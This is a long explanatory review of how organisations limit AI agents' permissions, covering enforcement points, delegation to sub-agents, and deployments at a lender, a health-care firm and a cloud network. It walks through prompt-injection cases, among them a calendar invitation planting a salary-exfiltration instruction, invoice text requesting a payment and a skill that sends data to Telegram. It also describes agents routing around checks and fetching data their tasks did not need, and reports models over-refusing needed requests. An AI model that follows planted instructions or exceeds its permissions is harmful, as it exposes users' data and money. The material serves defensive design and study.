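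A model's judgement also leaves poor evidence. The model may produce a plausible explanation for a refund, but that explanation does not record which rule was applied to which amount. An enforcement point can log the rule, and it will reach the same decision again given the same request, permissions and history.

Surapani and colleagues still recommend training as a first filter, because a model that rarely proposes forbidden actions causes fewer refusals and interrupts employees less often.

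An external check is of little use if the agent can go around it. Suppose the refund agent can also run code on a computer that stores a database password. It could write a refund straight into the accounts, and the enforcement point in front of the refund tool would never receive a request. The same problem arises if the agent can operate the bank's internal website through a browser. Every route to a payment has to pass through a check, including routes the bank built for people.

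It is difficult to show that the check covers every route to an action. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* says that an organisation needs evidence of where its protected entry points are. A signed record of a decision does not provide that evidence, because the signature doesn't show that the action took place as recorded or that every action went through the check. The paper also discusses an earlier protocol, CATP, in which important differences between sets of arguments could be lost before the system computed their fingerprint. If a refund record lost the account number this way, payments to two different people could look identical, and both records would have valid signatures.

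The best place for the check depends on what information it needs. Surapani and colleagues identify six possible positions:

- beside the model;
- in the software that runs the agent;
- in a wrapper around each tool;
- in a gateway in front of the tools;
- in the operating system;
- in the service that carries out the action.

A check close to the model has the most information about the task but is the easiest to bypass. A check inside the payment system is very hard to bypass, but it may receive only a valid credential and an amount, without the reason for the payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers. For the refund agent, the software that runs it could compare each request with the employee's instructions, and the payment system could enforce the £100 and £150 limits whatever the earlier checks decide.

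The decision itself can be fast. Tallam's program took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, with 32 policy rules and chains of up to 16 delegations. This excludes the time needed to contact other systems, which would probably account for most of the delay in a real bank.

### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels, rather than as a single decision about which tools an agent gets. An agent can be tightly limited at one level and still over-privileged at another.

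| Level | What the system limits | Possible limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can find | Transaction search and refunds, but no international transfers |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No refund before the agent has found a duplicate fee |
| Arguments | The object, recipient, amount or query | This customer's account, up to £100 |
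| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Fees from the last three months, without other payments |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Permission to search transactions but not to pay |

Hiding tools from an agent is the simplest measure, and research laboratories already use it. The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has an analysis assistant called APEXA with 60 tools. According to Du and colleagues, ordinary program logic sends each question to one of five specialised agents, each with only the tools for its own work. The agent that moves motors has no tool for destructive changes to files, so it cannot make them however a request is worded. It could still move a motor too far, which must be prevented at the argument level.

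Many existing permission systems limit the type of action an agent may take but not the action's arguments. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to an account, lets a user grant a permission such as "send email". Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary permission like this does not specify the recipient or the task. An agent that needs to email one customer a receipt may be able to email anyone. Newer OAuth extensions can carry more detail, but the systems involved must still interpret those details the same way.

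Limits on returned data matter because a model can't reliably ignore what it has read. If the transaction tool returns a customer's whole history, that history may include payments to a clinic or a political party that have nothing to do with a refund. A filter on the agent's final answer might catch some of this, but by then the information has reached the model and perhaps its supplier. In health care, Tallam would restrict what an agent can retrieve, so that an agent summarising one patient's heart condition never receives the rest of the record.

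Each additional level gives the bank another rule that could be wrong. A three-month limit on transactions would prevent the agent from refunding a fee the bank had charged twice every month for a year. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging these mechanisms by how often they block legitimate work and how much they burden users, as well as by how many attacks they stop, but they found no agreed way to do so.

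### A refused request, step by step

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an invented attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system creates a permission for this task that only allows reading that week's calendar.

The assistant requests the calendar entries, and the enforcement point allows the request. One of the invitations contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The system labels the text of the invitations as untrusted because anyone who can send an invitation could have written it. It does not assess whether the instruction is malicious.

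The model follows the deceptive instruction and queries the personnel system for the user's salary. The enforcement point blocks the query because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. The model then tries to email the outside address. The enforcement point blocks this too, since the user never delegated permission to send anything. It records the decision and the untrusted source behind the attempt. The user can later review the refusal and confirm it, approve the action once, or allow a narrower version.

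The task limit blocked the first request, regardless of the model's conclusions. Checking only the user's and the assistant's permissions could have let the request through, because the user is presumably entitled to look up their own salary and a general office assistant might well have access to the personnel system.

The outcome also depends on where the check runs. A check beside the model receives the email address but may have no record that it came from an invitation. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient. Unless it also receives information about the task, it must either block all outside email or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues conclude that only a check in the software coordinating the agent, with a record of where each piece of text came from, could decide in the way they describe. They would add a check at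 the email service for requests that bypass that software.

This is a worked illustration, not an experiment. Its weakest point is the label on the untrusted text, because once a model has summarised ten invitations, it is hard to tell which of them influenced a later request. Surapani and colleagues list this among the open problems. Refusing the salary request does not require solving this problem, because the personnel system is outside the task. But if a customer's forged letter leads the refund agent to request £80 for that customer, the request falls within all four sets of permissions, so the label may be the only warning.

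### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often delegate work to other agents, and permissions can expand in the process. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the task was read-only. The sub-agent recognises the agent, and the payment service recognises the sub-agent's own valid credential, so the service accepts the request even though nobody authorised a payment.

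To prevent this, a sub-agent's permissions must never exceed those of the agent that delegated to it (in Tallam's notation, Kᵢ₊₁ must be a subset of Kᵢ), and they must expire no later than the originals. Each party signs the permissions it passes on, so a sub-agent that altered them would invalidate the signature. Tallam's program rejects any attempt to pass on a permission that the delegator lacks. In testing, it rejected all 5,000 such attempts and computed the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated chains.

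The subset rule prevents an agent from giving a sub-agent more permissions than it has itself, but the agent could hand over all of them and still comply. Least privilege requires the sub-agent to receive only the permissions its part of the job needs. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to find duplicate charges, that sub-agent might receive permission to read one customer's transactions for five minutes. A second sub-agent that issues the refund might receive permission to make a single £80 payment to one account.

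Sub-agents need to draw on a single running total at the enforcement point. If the refund agent gave two sub-agents their own copies of its £150 daily limit, each would hold a legitimate subset of its permissions, but together they could refund £300.

Even a well-chosen limit may not capture what the user wanted. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The booking sub-agent may spend up to $1,500 on that route and date, and it finds a ticket for $847. The enforcement point can stop it from paying $1,600 or flying the user to Osaka, but not from buying a $1,400 ticket, because the permission does not express "cheapest". The coordinating agent could tighten the limit to $847 once it has the search results, but Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to represent that step.

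Judging by their documentation, popular agent platforms don't yet reduce permissions in this way. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, and found that when one agent calls another, it uses the permissions the organisation gave to its role instead of passing on a narrower version of what the user delegated. They also found no built-in way to narrow permissions between agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

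One suitable building block is the macaroon, a digital token that lets any holder add restrictions but nobody remove them. An agent could add "this account only" before passing one to a sub-agent. The payment system would still have to support that restriction, which is easier to arrange within one bank than between a bank and an outside supplier.

### Three designs and how far each has got

The following three designs limit agents in different ways. The first requires a second person, and researchers have built a prototype. The second places a fixed barrier in front of the equipment. It is a recommendation, although related controls are in use. The third takes permissions away during a task, and it has a working decision program but no complete system.

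In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio and submits trades. The fund in their example limits how much it may invest in companies with high emissions relative to their revenue, and in any single company. When the agent submits a trade, ordinary software checks it against those limits. The request cannot change the limits, and the figures come from other tools, not from the model.

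The system clears a trade that complies. If the trade breaks a rule and the portfolio manager asks for an exception, the system holds it until someone else approves it. The approver must be entitled to approve exceptions and must not have submitted the trade. Yu and colleagues tested three attempts to approve a held trade. The system refused a portfolio manager, who lacked the entitlement, and the submitter, even with the entitlement. It accepted a compliance officer.

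The second refusal matters more because a system that checked only roles would have allowed the action. The result also depends on whom the system records as the submitter. If it recorded the agent, a portfolio manager who held the entitlement could approve a trade that the agent had submitted on the manager's own instructions.

The researchers did not connect the working prototype to a system for placing orders, so it records cleared trades without executing them. They ran seven kinds of question three times each, and the prototype held every trade that broke the rules. These tests are too few to show how the design would perform against a determined attacker or on a busy trading desk. The software also cannot detect whether the compliance officer read the request before approving it. For delayed actions, the broader design requires a new permission check at execution, which would matter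 if an approval arrived hours after the request.

At the Advanced Photon Source, agents help operate X-ray instruments through control software called EPICS, which represents each motor position, detector reading or other setting as a channel that a program can read or change. Du and colleagues recommend putting a dedicated gateway between the agents' computer and EPICS. The gateway would expose only selected channels, make them read-only by default, and allow changes only to those that a particular job needs.

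The gateway would apply the same limits whatever the agent's code did, even if the agent wrote a script that opened its own connection. Du and colleagues call it the most robust place to separate reading from writing, and would keep the checks inside individual tools as a second layer. A bank could do something similar by giving the refund agent a network connection that reaches only the refund service. Such a barrier is simple and hard to bypass through persuasion, but it can't distinguish a sensible change to a permitted channel from a foolish one.

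Du and colleagues do not report having built the gateway, but the facility uses two related controls. One is BAIT MCP, a tool server that sends agents' commands through a queue. The queue performs one operation at a time, so it refuses an agent's attempt to change a setting while a scan is running, although reading is still possible. This protection covers only commands sent through the queue, so a person or program with a separate connection can still move a motor. BAIT MCP also doesn't ask anyone to confirm a change, so the equipment moves without review unless the software running the agent asks for confirmation.

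The other control is in Osprey, a platform for agents that work with the particle accelerator itself. Osprey checks each proposed change against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. The accelerator has a few million channels, and most of the agents' work involves only reading them. At the Advanced Photon Source, agents can currently make changes only within well-defined procedures, such as a scan that measures the electron beam. Of the three designs, this is the closest to the refund agent's limits, and it operates on real equipment. But Osprey cannot yet settle conflicts between two agents that try to control the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues say this has caused no practical difficulty so far because write access is so restricted.

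**Removing permissions during a task.** Most systems can only allow or refuse a request. Tallam proposes several further responses, including Narrow, which lets the agent continue with fewer permissions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Once it opens a confidential document, Narrow removes its permission to send outside email, but the agent can still finish other parts of the job, such as writing a summary for a colleague.

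The refund agent could use Narrow to follow the rule David C passed on, under which a model's privileges fall when it reads an outsider's text. It would start in execute mode and lose permission to issue refunds as soon as it opened a customer's letter, but it could still draft a refund for an employee to handle. This would be less restrictive than keeping the agent in propose mode all day, because it could issue refunds automatically in conversations where it needs only the bank's own records.

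When an agent's permissions are narrowed, the change has to reach every system that enforces them. If the agent obtained a payment credential before it opened the letter, and the payment system still accepts that credential, the agent can still make payments. This is another reason to issue credentials only when they are needed and make them expire quickly. The policy also needs to specify precisely what triggers the change, because an agent that loses access to outside email after opening any internal document would be of little use to a sales team.

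Tallam wrote a program that makes these decisions and tested it on an agent that reads something confidential and then tries to send a message outside. The program returned Narrow, as intended. Tallam simulated both the agent and the systems that would carry out the decision, so the test shows that the rules are consistent and fast to compute, but not that existing agent software can apply them. Tallam also notes that this software almost always allows an outside check just before a tool call, but few products expose the agent's plan earlier. A bank could probably narrow permissions between tool calls, but would find it harder to intervene while the agent was deciding what to do.

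## What happened when regulated firms limited their agents this way?

Regulated firms rarely publish what happened after they limited an agent in production. One exception is *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, in which Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check applicants for a US consumer-credit product. They do not name the lender, but they report three failures as well as the gains.

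### Checking credit applicants

Lenders have to verify who their customers are, a process called Know Your Customer (KYC). Before it had agents, one lender did this with a mix of automated rules and manual review. It handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the lender could not always reconstruct why it had turned someone down. That was a legal risk, because US lenders must give refused applicants the actual reasons.

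In the new system, a coordinating agent ran four sub-agents in a fixed order. One verified identity documents, one retrieved data from a credit bureau, one checked which policy on bank transfers applied, and one decided whether the applicant needed an extra identity check. They used tools for document verification, bureau data, policy lookup and transfer checks. The coordinating agent then used their results to recommend passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and gave reasons. People handled the referred cases.

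About four in five cases then finished the same day without a reviewer. The rest went to people, who completed them within a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before. If an automated case takes two hours and every referred case takes a further full week, the average is about a day and a half:

2 hours + (0.2 × 168 hours) ≈ 36 hours

That would probably still beat the old process, although the lender's earlier figure is a median and not an average.

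Guda and colleagues say that the automated path grew without extra review staff, and that the review queue grew with the referral rate rather than total volume. The second claim is hard to follow, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. At 500 cases a day, reviewers would receive 100, as many as the old process handled in total.

The lender also restricted the data its agents could use. The model never received an applicant's original documents. Other software extracted the fields that the check required and removed personal details or replaced them with tokens, and the key linking tokens to people stayed inside the lender's own systems. This left fewer routes for prompt injection, but a crafted value in a permitted field could still reach the model. When a case depended on something outside the chosen fields, the agents could not decide it, so it went to a reviewer. Some of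 the one-in-five referrals therefore resulted from the narrower access, but the paper does not report how many.

### Permissions that nobody could justify

The tools were much less restricted at first. The lender's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description and could not tie a login to one agent's task, so the agents received broad production service accounts.

Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified. The auditors objected that the agents could do more than a KYC case required, though they did not find that any agent had abused a tool. Guda and colleagues treat this as a control failure even if nobody ever attacks the system, because the lender has to show that an agent could not have exceeded its job. A log can't show this, because the refund agent could have had permission to send international transfers all year without ever sending one.

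They also argue that an agent with tools it doesn't need already breaches the EU AI Act. That reading is doubtful unless the supplier's instructions restrict access, but the audit finding doesn't depend on it. They describe the broad accounts as the default before remediation but do not report how many permissions the lender removed, how long that took or whether anything stopped working.

### The controlled tool call

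Guda and colleagues treated the layer between the agents and their tools as the enforcement point. They publish a reference algorithm for it, which handles each call in this order:

1. Build a record containing the case number, the requested step, a digital fingerprint of the data and a reference to the policy in use.
2. Check that this agent may use this tool and this capability.
3. Check that this class of data may cross the boundary.
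4. Check that the policy reference is valid.
5. Log the call, and only then run the tool.
6. Log fingerprints of the input and the result.

If any check fails, the software logs the refusal and sends the case to a person. Logging the call before running the tool helps after a crash, because the log then has a record of the call that never finished.

The least-privilege check in step 2 has a formal version:

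cap(e) ∈ Allowed(role(e), workflow(e))

Here e is one tool call and cap(e) is the capability it uses. Allowed is the set of capabilities the lender has approved for that agent's role in that workflow. For example, the identity agent's set for new credit applications might contain "read document" and "verify document". If the agent requests a bureau report, the enforcement point refuses the call because that capability is not in the set.

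This condition checks less than the intersection rule for the refund agent, which also tested the user, the amount and the customer. As written, it would let the identity agent read any applicant's documents. But the algorithm passes the case number to the authorisation check, so a lender could add a test that the document belongs to the case.

In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft describe more than 20 agents that help run a cloud provider's network. An agent with permission to query devices, and no limit on which ones, could have mapped the entire network. They concluded that permission for an operation was not enough, so they also limited the values an agent may supply.

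### What the theorem proves

The least-privilege condition is one of five that Guda and colleagues require of every case. The other four are:

- every step carries the same case number;
- every policy the agents used was approved and in force;
- the model received only redacted data;
- the basis of the decision can be reconstructed from the log.

After the agents reach a decision, and before the lender saves it, another algorithm retrieves the case's log and tests the five conditions. The paper's theorem is that this algorithm returns "complete" if and only if all five hold. If it returns anything else, the case goes to a person. An auditor can therefore check whether the lender met the conditions with only a case number.

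The proof is short, and much of it follows from the algorithm's final step, which tests the conditions directly. Whether the result holds at a real lender depends on the assumptions.

The most important assumption is that no route bypasses the gate. If an engineer writes a script that contacts the credit bureau directly, the log receives no entry for that call and its numbering has no gap, so the algorithm can still return "complete". Guda and colleagues call this the dominant practical failure mode.

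The theorem also assumes that the allowed set is correct, because the proof shows only that the agents' actions matched the lender's list of permissions. If someone mistakenly gives the identity agent permission to change credit limits, every such change will pass. The theorem further assumes that the log records every field needed to check the conditions, that nobody can rewrite the log, and that the redaction software recognises personal data and runs inside the permitted boundary.

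Even if every assumption holds, a complete record can document a wrong decision. The final test also runs after the tools have run. This suits an onboarding system whose tools mostly look things up, because the lender can still stop a mistaken refusal. But if the refund agent's tool had already moved the money, only the checks before the tool call could have prevented the loss.

### An allowed set with no date

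The condition for policies includes time. A policy counts only if it was approved and in force at the moment the agents used it:

approved(policy) ∧ effective(policy, t(e))

The condition for permissions has no such term. Suppose the identity agent needs to run a bank-account check in January. In June the lender gives that work to another agent but leaves the permission in place. In December the identity agent can still run the check. The capability is still in the allowed set, so the condition holds and the case comes back "complete".

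A missing date can also make a correct case look wrong. If the lender removes the permission in June, an auditor who tests a case from May against the current set will find a violation that never happened. The paper's code includes a test in which the lender revokes a capability after a case has closed, but the published condition does not specify which set applies.

A lender could fix this by giving each allowed set a version number and dates, and checking each call against the version in force when it was made. The auditor would then know which rules applied. A call using an unneeded permission would still pass if nobody had removed that permission from the version in force.

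### Does least privilege let a lender process more cases?

Guda and colleagues argue that least privilege improves performance as well as security. Their starting point is a ceiling on the number of cases a system can process:

T ≤ min(R/d)

For each outside tool, R is the number of calls the provider accepts in a given period, and d is the number of calls each case needs. The smallest R/d among the tools is the maximum number of cases that can be handled in that period.

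Suppose, with invented numbers, that the credit bureau accepts 600 calls an hour. The lender can then process at most 300 cases an hour if its agents make two calls per case, or 120 if they make five. A document-verification service that accepts 400 calls an hour, and needs one call per case, would not be the bottleneck in either situation.

The paper argues that least privilege raises the ceiling because limiting which tools an agent can call also limits d. This is true for tools the lender removes. If the agents had been making pointless calls to a fraud database with a very low limit, removing that tool could speed everything up. But the drop from 300 cases to 120 comes from repeated calls to the bureau tool, which the agents are supposed to use. That tool is in the allowed set, so the fifth call passes the check just as the first did.

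Preventing that requires a quota, such as two bureau calls per case. The lender would have to set it carefully, because an agent may need to retry a call that failed when the connection dropped. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard the lender's agents used to reach their tools, lists access controls and rate limits as separate requirements for the servers that provide tools. Malik and colleagues likewise give each agent a quota for each tool, on top of its permissions, to stop runaway loops.

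The formula describes a real constraint, since providers' rate limits and prices cap the speed of the lender's automated path. But Guda and colleagues do not report measured values for R or d, or throughput before and after they narrowed the permissions.

### Three failures

The lender's compliance team decided that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. An automated feed delivered the new policy to the agents' document store, where a person had to approve each new version before the agents could use it. Until someone approved it, the agents kept following the old policy and put those applicants through the extra check.

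Internal audit discovered the problem, which the agents and the system's monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues consider it the most consequential failure of the deployment and a possible breach of consumer-protection law, but they do not report how many customers it affected or for how long. No agent had exceeded its tool permissions. The published algorithm for choosing a policy could have made the same mistake, because it selects the newest approved version. Guda and colleagues propose sending the affected cases to people when a newer version is waiting for approval. This would spare customers some needless checks but make the review queue longer.

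Their account is unclear about the order of events. In one passage, they attribute the failure to the wait for human approval, which suggests that a safeguard caused it. In another, they describe the approval step and version check as the remedy that followed, which suggests that the lender didn't yet have a safeguard when the failure happened.

Another failure was that the tools' logs, though useful to engineers for debugging, carried no case number. An auditor who began with a refused application could not reliably find the tool calls that had led to the refusal. The lender had to change every tool to accept and pass on a case number, then retest each one. After that, internal audit could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. Guda and colleagues advise organisations to settle this requirement before they build their tools, to avoid reworking all of them later. An overlooked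 tool, or one that staff can still reach by an older route, would also violate the theorem's main assumption.

The lender found no fix for the last failure. The credit product required applicants to have both a mobile number and an email address so that it could confirm logins through both. Roughly one in nine applicants had only one, often because they had lost access to an old email account. They could not use the automated process, however creditworthy they were. The lender considered a separate route for them but abandoned it, because one channel was not secure enough and a recovery process would have cost more than the product could support. US law is unsettled on what a lender owes such applicants.

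The headline result leaves out these applicants because it counts only cases that entered the system. Out of 900 applicants, about 100 cannot start, 640 finish the same day and 160 go to a reviewer, so the same-day share of all applicants is about 71%, not 80%. The two-channel rule, not any limit on the agents' permissions, excluded these people. Guda and colleagues don't report how many of them the earlier process served, so it's unclear whether automation made their position worse.

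The deployment is good evidence that over-privilege can arise in a working financial system and that an ordinary access review can find it. It doesn't reliably show what narrower permissions achieve, because the lender also introduced automation, case numbers, redaction and policy controls, and nobody compared the same agents under broad and narrow permissions. The faster processing most plausibly came from automation. Outsiders can't check the account because the lender keeps its audit records confidential. Anyone can test the theorem with the public code, but only on synthetic applicants, not on the production system.

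### Nine agents at a health-care company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a health-care deployment that began with far fewer restrictions. It covers nine agents at a company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agent types it names do research and development, operations and security auditing, and none does clinical work. Maiti is an executive at the health-technology company Commure.

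The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that can give an agent full use of a computer's command line. Maiti's design restricts them mainly by controlling the environment they run in. A sandbox separates each agent from the underlying machine. A separate program holds the passwords and keys, adds them to the agent's requests and limits the rate of those requests. Network rules let each agent contact only listed destinations. For example, a development agent can reach its model provider, the code-hosting site GitHub and a project-management service. A final layer labels untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the four.

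These permissions limit which sites an agent may contact, whereas the lender's condition limits which operations it may perform. An agent that can reach GitHub might read code there, delete it or publish something private, depending on its credentials. But a network rule also applies to any program the agent writes, which a check inside one tool would miss.

Maiti maps six kinds of risk to HIPAA's Security Rule. Exposed credentials and unrestricted commands fall under access control, unrestricted outgoing traffic under transmission security, and database queries under audit controls. Configuration differences that develop between agents fall under the duty to evaluate security regularly. A compliance officer could use this mapping to check for missing controls, but it doesn't show that the controls work or that a regulator would accept them.

 

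The company uses an audit agent to check the machines for exposed credentials, unsafe file permissions and inconsistent configurations. Its first audit, on 11 March 2026, found twelve keys in one agent's start-up file, another key exposed in the same way on a second machine, and two credential files that any program on their machines could read. The company fixed these four high-severity problems the same day. Medium-severity problems, including access tokens in working folders, remained open. Six of the nine machines had no problems above low severity. As at the lender, the problem was excess access, and Maiti does not report any misuse. The audit agent itself could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

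The abstract describes the four-layer design as deployed, but the body of the paper calls it the "current migration target". The table compares the latest machine set-up with that target.

| Control | Set-up of 9 March 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | In files that only their owner can read | In a separate program |
| Outgoing traffic | Filtering of website names | A list of destinations for each agent |
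| Isolation | Separate user accounts | A sandbox |
| Untrusted text | Written rules for the model | Rules, labels and verified sender details |

Maiti also reports 90 days of results, but the dated stages cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven attack patterns from earlier research, but puts the number at nine in the conclusion. Maiti's own list shows eight fully covered. Of the other three, one is harmless cooperation between agents, one is outside the design's scope and one is only partly covered. The patterns come from Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week laboratory study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents. Maiti matched defences to those cases on paper and does not report repeating the attacks against the nine agents.

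### Measuring the limits themselves

Malik and colleagues report that their limits blocked legitimate work in 0.3% of operations, a figure missing from the reports on the other two deployments. Their agents can't change network devices directly, so they pass proposed changes to fixed, pre-tested procedures that have narrow permission to make them. Over eight months the system recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. The agents also regularly requested tools outside their scope because the model mistakenly treated them as available, so the refusals were useful even without an attacker. These are the company's own figures, with no comparison group, and they can't include violations that the system failed to detect.

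A controlled experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a limit. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. One tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers, and two others returned clinical information without them. Some tasks, such as confirming a date of birth, required identifiers, while others, such as assessing kidney function, did not.

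Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers for tasks that didn't need them, and GPT-5.5 stopped doing so once its instructions restricted access. The other three models still fetched unneeded identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials under the strictest written policy. In about half to nine-tenths of those calls, the final answer contained no identifiers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the access. Instructions could also make a model too cautious. Under a milder instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identifier requests its tasks required.

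Lee and colleagues then tested three ways of checking a call before it ran, using 5,188 calls that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had proposed under the strictest policy.

| What made the decision | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| A different model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

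The fixed rule is much like the lender's allowed set, since it permits a tool for some kinds of work and blocks it for others. Its perfect score is a best case, because the researchers gave it the same task labels they used to score the results. In a hospital, someone would have to write those labels, and clinical notes often mix identifiers with medical facts. If a hospital wrongly labelled date-of-birth checks as needing no identifiers, the rule would block them all.

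## Can permissions be narrowed automatically to each task?

Lee and colleagues' fixed rule made no mistakes because the researchers had labelled every task in advance. A rule like that could work for the refund agent, whose tasks are nearly all alike, but not for a more general assistant. Suppose a company gives its finance team an agent that answers questions about invoices, pays suppliers and sends emails. A role fixed in advance has to cover all those jobs, so the agent can still pay suppliers when an employee only wants to know when an invoice is due. Several research groups have built software to work out narrower permissions for each request. They have published tests on benchmarks and in sandboxes, but not in working banks or hospitals.

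### Hiding tools, refusing calls and limiting arguments

The software might hide the payment tool from the model until the agent has a reason to pay someone. Hiding the tool restricts the agent only if the software also rejects calls to hidden tools, because the model may still generate a hidden tool's name. Alternatively, the software could list every tool for the model and use a separate check to refuse calls that don't fit the task, such as a payment when the employee asked for a due date.

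Neither method necessarily limits how much an agent can pay. An agent asked to pay the cleaner's £400 invoice needs the payment tool, and might use it to pay £4,000. To prevent that, the software has to derive limits on the tool's arguments from the request, in this case one payment of £400 to the cleaner.

What a task needs also depends on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The outside plan may use every permission it has, even though the task could be done with far fewer. They argue that an agent should first look for a good enough plan π whose required permissions, A(π), fall within those it already holds, G:

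A(π) ⊆ G

An agent should request more permissions only if it can't find a less intrusive plan that would work. Software that takes the agent's plan as given can remove permissions the plan doesn't use, but it can't detect that a less intrusive plan would have worked.

### SkillScope: checking skills before anyone uses them

Skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that give agents new procedures. Many come from public marketplaces. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill called deep-work, which tracks a user's working sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the last week's chart, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history to send out.

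Their system, SkillScope, looks for sensitive actions like these. It treats an action *a* as excessive for a request *p* if the request does not authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it:

excessive(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)

The same action can be excessive for one request and legitimate for another. Sending the report to Telegram would be fine if the user had asked for that. SkillScope therefore tests each suspicious action against several requests:

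1. Ordinary software and a model map the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions, such as "read file" or "send report".
2. The model picks out actions that do not clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. The model writes sample requests that would lead an agent to each of those actions.
4. SkillScope runs each request twice in a sandbox, once normally and once with the action disabled.
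5. The model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.
6. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that an agent should take an excessive action only when a request calls for it.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope with GPT-5.1 on 200 published skills labelled by hand. It identified 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. The best of six existing scanners found 86 and wrongly flagged 12, although such scanners mostly look for malicious skills rather than excessive actions. Individual actions were harder to judge. SkillScope flagged an action as excessive in 33 of the 230 cases where it was acceptable for the task.

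After the rewriting, the number of excessive actions fell from 472 to 54, counting an action once for each task in which it ran. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with only 144 when the researchers simply disabled the actions. They measured cost but not delay. The analysis used about 47,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per skill, which a marketplace would pay for once per version.

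SkillScope also flagged excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or about one in ten. A manual check of 300 of the flagged skills suggested that about 94% of the findings were correct. A model wrote the requests, so the one-in-ten figure shows how many skills can exceed a request, not how often they have done so for actual users.

SkillScope has a weakness as a control because it writes the new conditions into the skill's instructions and relies on the agent's own model to decide whether a request satisfies them. In four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, between 27 and 38 of 279 excessive actions still ran after SkillScope rewrote the instructions. Wu and colleagues attribute some of these cases to long surrounding text that caused the agent to miss a condition. A bank could use SkillScope to find excessive actions, but it would still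 need an enforcement point to block them.

The definition of "excessive" also does not fully suit regulated work. Suppose a payment skill records each payment in an audit log. The user did not ask for the log, and the payment succeeds without it, so SkillScope might flag the logging as excessive unless the skill's description makes clear that logging is part of the job. An organisation would have to mark such steps as compulsory.

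### Causal gating: showing a risky tool only when the next step needs it

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the agent's next step needs it and the system has a trusted record that someone or something has authorised it.

Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its level of risk, and the facts that would authorise its use. The finance team's payment tool might need an invoice and a supplier's account number, produce the fact "invoice paid", and require the fact "payment confirmed" as authorisation. At each step, the software searches for a route from the facts it has to the user's goal. It then shows the model a tool *t* for the next step on that route only if

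risk(t) = low, or authorisation(t) ⊆ current facts

If the employee wants only a due date, the route does not include a payment, so the payment tool never appears. If the employee wants to pay, the software first shows a tool that confirms the payment, then the payment tool. If no trusted tool can supply the confirmation, the payment tool stays hidden.

The software also has to choose between routes. It gives each route a score, and the lowest score wins:

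score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The software picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. The organisation sets λ, and a higher value makes the software avoid risk more. Suppose one route uses a single high-risk tool and another takes three low-risk steps. They score 1 + 4λ and 3, so the software picks the safer route only if λ is above 0.5. If λ is lower, it picks the shorter route, and the task fails because nobody has authorised the high-risk tool. A lower λ can therefore block more legitimate work, even though it looks more permissive.

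Iyer and Babu built a benchmark, RiskGate, with about 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. It has 102 ordinary tasks and 80 in which a risky tool looks useful but the agent either doesn't need it or isn't yet authorised to use it. They also created 240 attacks by planting instructions in the text the tools returned. Their first test used a simple program that obeys any planted instruction if it can see the tool the instruction calls for.

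| Tools the program could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 75% |
| Those the next step needed | 25% |
| Those the next step needed, with authorisation for risky ones | 0% |

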